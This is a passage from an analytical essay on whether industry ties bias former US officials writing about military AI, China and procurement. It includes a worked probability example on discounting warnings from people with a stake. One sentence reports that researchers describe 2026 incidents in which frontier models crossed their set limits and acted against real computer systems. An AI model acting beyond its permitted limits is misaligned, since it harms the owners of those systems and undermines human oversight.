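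Several survey respondents suspected a commercial motive. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues quote one who said that companies would keep manipulating definitions of AGI "to create hype for investment". That charge is plausible against companies that need investors, but there is little evidence that it applies to the former officials, apart from those who use an executive's forecast.

### Whether China is the rival

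Nearly all the tied authors describe China as America's main competitor in AI. Their ties don't explain this view well, because many of them held it in government, where it was part of their job. Chorev and Predd, Beall and Danzig also treat China as a competitor.

A career in national security may explain the threat framing better than money does. Danzig, discussing the National Security Agency, described how a profession narrows what people notice. He wondered whether his own background made him want more attention to security in AI policy. An official who has spent 30 years preparing for war with China will probably see a new technology as part of that contest, even without owning shares.

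Graylin's background supports the same explanation, though he takes the opposite view. He worked in China for about 18 years and moved back to the United States a couple of years before the podcast, and he describes Chinese AI companies as fighting one another for a crowded market. His experience could make him better informed about them, or too sympathetic. He has also worked in technology for decades and still rejects the idea of a race, so industry ties in general don't make people believe in it.

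Ties are more likely to affect what an author wants to do about China. Pottinger and O'Brien both regard China as a dangerous rival but disagree about chip controls. Pottinger's position helps Anthropic, but O'Brien's clients are secret, so nobody outside his firm can say whether business interests explain the disagreement.

People can also see China as a rival without wanting to race. In the survey, 61 percent of respondents thought the United States should pursue arms control agreements for weapons that use AI. When asked to choose between speed and safety in AI development, 38 percent preferred a balance, 32 percent leaned toward safety and 29 percent toward speed.

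### Whether spending and procurement are the answer

The evidence that ties matter is strongest for spending and procurement, though only moderate. In these areas, authors recommend that the government buy what their own companies sell, and Schmidt's recommendations became more specific after he founded a drone company. Similarly, the television analyst Barry McCaffrey asked Congress for as many armored vehicles as his client wanted to sell.

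Many people with no known product to sell share Schmidt's complaint that the Pentagon buys too slowly, so the complaint would exist without him. About a quarter of the survey's answers on what holds back military AI mentioned slow and outdated procurement. Beall wants to remove the bureaucratic barriers that keep AI from soldiers, and Danzig wants the Pentagon to "get out of bed".

The two groups differ more over the dangers of buying from AI companies. Respondents often worried that the government depends on these companies for its technical knowledge, can't test their claims and could pay too much. Some feared that companies would use this dependence to shape policy. Buchanan and Collins, by contrast, wanted AI companies to help explain the technology to the officials who regulate them. Danzig also favored close cooperation with companies, but his first request was for more expertise inside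 the government.

Other writers recommend spending on different things. In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that resilience and risk management should be central to America's AI strategy. A country could follow that advice by testing systems more carefully and keeping ways to work without AI when it fails. Companies can sell products and services for resilience too, but a government that follows the advice may buy AI more slowly and from more suppliers.

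This difference is consistent with ties affecting which problems authors mention, but it doesn't prove that they do. The survey asked people directly about gaps and constraints, while essayists can choose their subjects. Milley and Schmidt also discussed some dangers of military AI and asked for continuous testing. A fairer comparison would ask authors with and without ties to review the same proposed purchase.

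### The critics' case

Critics can accept that most of these authors are sincere. Their best argument is that when companies repeatedly employ, fund and promote people whose opinions suit them, those opinions become much easier to hear than others, even if each appointment is reasonable.

The Atlantic, NPR and O'Brien's firm left some ties undisclosed. Critics would have less reason to suspect that the ties mattered if authors and editors had consistently disclosed them.

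These authors also have unusual access to power. Schmidt's commission wrote text that Congress put into law, and several of the others could return to senior posts. They are part of a large effort to influence AI policy. In *Generative Influence*, a report for the consumer group Public Citizen, Tanglis and O'Grady found that more than a quarter of all federal lobbyists now work on AI. A former official can publish an essay supporting the same policy as a lobbyist without having to register, as lobbyists must.

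Companies can use the officials' warnings in their marketing. Booz Allen, a contractor whose board O'Brien later joined, opened its response to the Schmidt commission's final report with the line that America was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". Such a warning is more persuasive from a federal commission than from a company that sells AI to the government.

This case is weak where it moves from influence on the debate to influence on an author. Critics who say money bought a particular opinion need evidence about that person, and for most of these authors they have only a job title and a coincidence of interests.

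### The defenders' case

Defenders can point first to expertise. Danzig said senior levels of government had far too little real knowledge of AI, and many survey respondents agreed. Officials who want to understand frontier models or drone production have to learn from people who work on them. Excluding everyone with a tie would leave the debate to people with fewer conflicts of interest but often less recent experience.

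Most of them have also been consistent in their views, and it is hard to argue that a payment caused an opinion that came before it. But companies would naturally choose the most consistent supporters of policies they like, so consistency doesn't resolve the complaint about who gets heard.

Several authors have also given advice against their apparent interests. Nakasone defended OpenAI's main competitor, Schmidt accepted restraints on the AI industry, and Sullivan opposed sales by a company whose shares his client owned. These examples are better evidence of independence than general statements about safety. Still, each author may have had a less obvious reason, such as protecting a reputation or the industry as a whole.

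Some of the warnings have proved correct. Armies did need large numbers of cheap drones and interceptors. The danger from AI in cyberattacks has become clearer, and people outside the companies now describe it in similar terms. Sulmeyer argued in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (2026) that a shortage of human experts had limited the effects of past attacks and that AI would ease that shortage. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, called for stronger security across society, according to Galvin's *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* (2026).

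Concerns about control have also become less theoretical, and it would have been wrong to dismiss them as marketing. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe several incidents in July and August 2026 in which frontier models crossed the limits set for them and acted against real computer systems.

But an accurate warning can come with a bad recommendation. The arrival of drone swarms supports the view that the Army needed interceptors, but it is weak evidence on whether the Army should have bought Schmidt's. Likewise, the incidents in 2026 are a reason to worry about powerful models, but Sullivan, Beall and Graylin would respond to them with quite different policies.

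### How much to discount a warning

An example with invented numbers shows how a tie should affect a reader's trust. Suppose a reader knows only that 100 of 200 possible dangers are real and the rest are false alarms. Each one then has an even chance of being real.

An author with no tie warns about 90 of the real dangers and 30 of the false ones. Since 90 of these 120 warnings are correct, a warning raises the reader's belief that a danger is real from 50 to 75 percent. An author with a tie warns about 95 of the real dangers and 70 of the false ones. Since 95 of these 165 warnings are correct, a warning raises the reader's belief to only about 58 percent.

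The author with ties misses fewer real dangers than the author without them, but also warns about most of the false ones, so readers learn much less from that author's warnings. This is true whether the company changed the author's mind or hired someone who was always quick to warn.

Silence from the tied author is much more informative. This author does not warn about five real dangers and 30 false ones, so when no warning comes, the chance that the danger is real falls to about 14 percent, close to the 12.5 percent for the untied author. Readers therefore have good reason to take seriously someone who would profit from alarm but says there is no need for it.

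How much a tie should lower a reader's trust in a warning depends heavily on how many false alarms the author raises. If the tied author warned about 40 false dangers instead of 70, a warning would raise the reader's belief to 70 percent, and the tie would hardly matter. Nobody has measured these rates for Schmidt, Nakasone or any of the others. A reader can reasonably trust them somewhat less on subjects where they have a stake, but can only guess exactly how much less.

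Warnings from several tied authors are also weaker evidence than they seem. In the example, a second tied author's warning would raise the reader's belief from 58 to about 65 percent if that author had judged the danger independently. If both authors had relied on the same company briefing, the second warning would barely change the reader's belief.

All these numbers measure how far to rely on someone's word, so they don't apply to an argument that readers can check themselves. Graylin said that Chinese models were within two or three percent of American ones on benchmark tests. A reader who distrusts him because of his investments can check the Stanford AI Index, which Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite as putting the gap at about three points in 2026, down from 17 in 2023.

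Graylin's ties may still affect what he concludes from the small gap on the benchmark. He thinks it shows that America is wasting money on a race, while a supporter of chip controls could say it shows how urgently the country needs them. The benchmark can't settle that disagreement, so readers have to examine the rest of each argument.

Readers can check some parts of many claims about AI and war, but not others. For example, anyone can compare the price of an interceptor drone with the price of the drone it is meant to destroy. But few people outside the armed forces and the company that makes the interceptor know how often it misses. A reader who has only the company owner's word for that should give it less weight, because the owner has a financial interest.
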